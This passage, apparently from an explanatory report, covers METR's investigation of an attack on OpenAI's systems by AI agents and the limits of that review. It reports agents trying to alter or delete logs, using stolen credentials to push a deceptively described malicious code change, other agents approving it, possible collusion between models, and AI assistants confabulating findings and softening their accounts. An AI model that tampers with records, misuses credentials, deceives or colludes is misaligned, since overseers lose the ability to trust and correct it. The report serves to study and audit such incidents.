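The collection of messages has a similar weakness, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the messages by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied them. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed, and it considers serious alteration unlikely. Ordinary technical faults had also removed small parts of most transcripts. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and from this estimated that its transcripts covered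 a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board.

A log is usually the best check on an explanation because the party under suspicion did not write it. When an agent can interfere with its own log, investigators need a second record that the agent could not reach, such as one kept by the system that received its commands. Railway's record of the delete command was such a record in the PocketOS case, although nobody there had reason to doubt the agent's log.

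### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked samples but had to accept much of it without checking.

The investigators caught several errors by the AI agents assisting them, some only after a while. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of data, which METR calls confabulated. The investigators therefore had the same problem with their AI assistants as with the AI systems they were investigating.

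The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The assistant's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second assistant to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents had approved the change. METR worries that its examples may therefore be too charitable to the agents. Anthropic's monitor had failed in much the same way when it read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions.

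Critics' sharper objection was that GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. If such models were willing to protect one another, this method would fail when it mattered most. Critics asked why METR had not used a model from another developer. METR acknowledges the risk. It noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident it would have detected them. It also says an investigation on this scale would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

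AISI's study has a milder version of the problem. Opus 5 ran the simulated scenarios and classified the results, including its own, which were among the best. Nothing suggests that it favoured itself, but a judge from another developer would have removed the doubt.

### Limits on METR's access

Another complaint was that METR never had access to the model behind most of the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and closed to research after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a dangerous model is a reasonable precaution, but it prevented METR from changing one detail to see whether the behaviour changed, as Anthropic and AISI had done with Mythos 5.

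METR's investigation was also limited to seven questions it had agreed with OpenAI, on matters such as the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and any attempts at concealment. The questions covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, but agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. METR did not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

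OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a description of the terms. METR states that the report omits nothing important to its conclusions except where marked. One marked omission concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which might have been a starting point for explaining the behaviour. OpenAI also suggested changes of emphasis and tone, and METR adopted some.

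METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its substantive findings. Critics replied that an investigator whose next invitation depends on the company can't be called independent. They describe the incentive fairly, but the report contains a good deal that must have been uncomfortable for OpenAI to publish, and OpenAI twice gave METR more data when it asked.

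To investigate root causes, METR wants much more access than it had. The Decoder lists METR's requirements: the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigation would also retrain models without particular parts of that data. AISI could run Mythos 5 and reproduce its behaviour, but it did not have the training data. So far, only developers have had everything METR lists.

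### The reviews still to come

METR has agreed to examine Anthropic's own incidents on broader terms. Anthropic announced in September that METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees with permission to share confidential information. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI is giving METR its transcripts too. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published either review.

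In August, before METR had reported anything, Anthropic was gathering transcripts to share with it and found a set that its own first search had missed. That set contained the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found no other incidents as serious.
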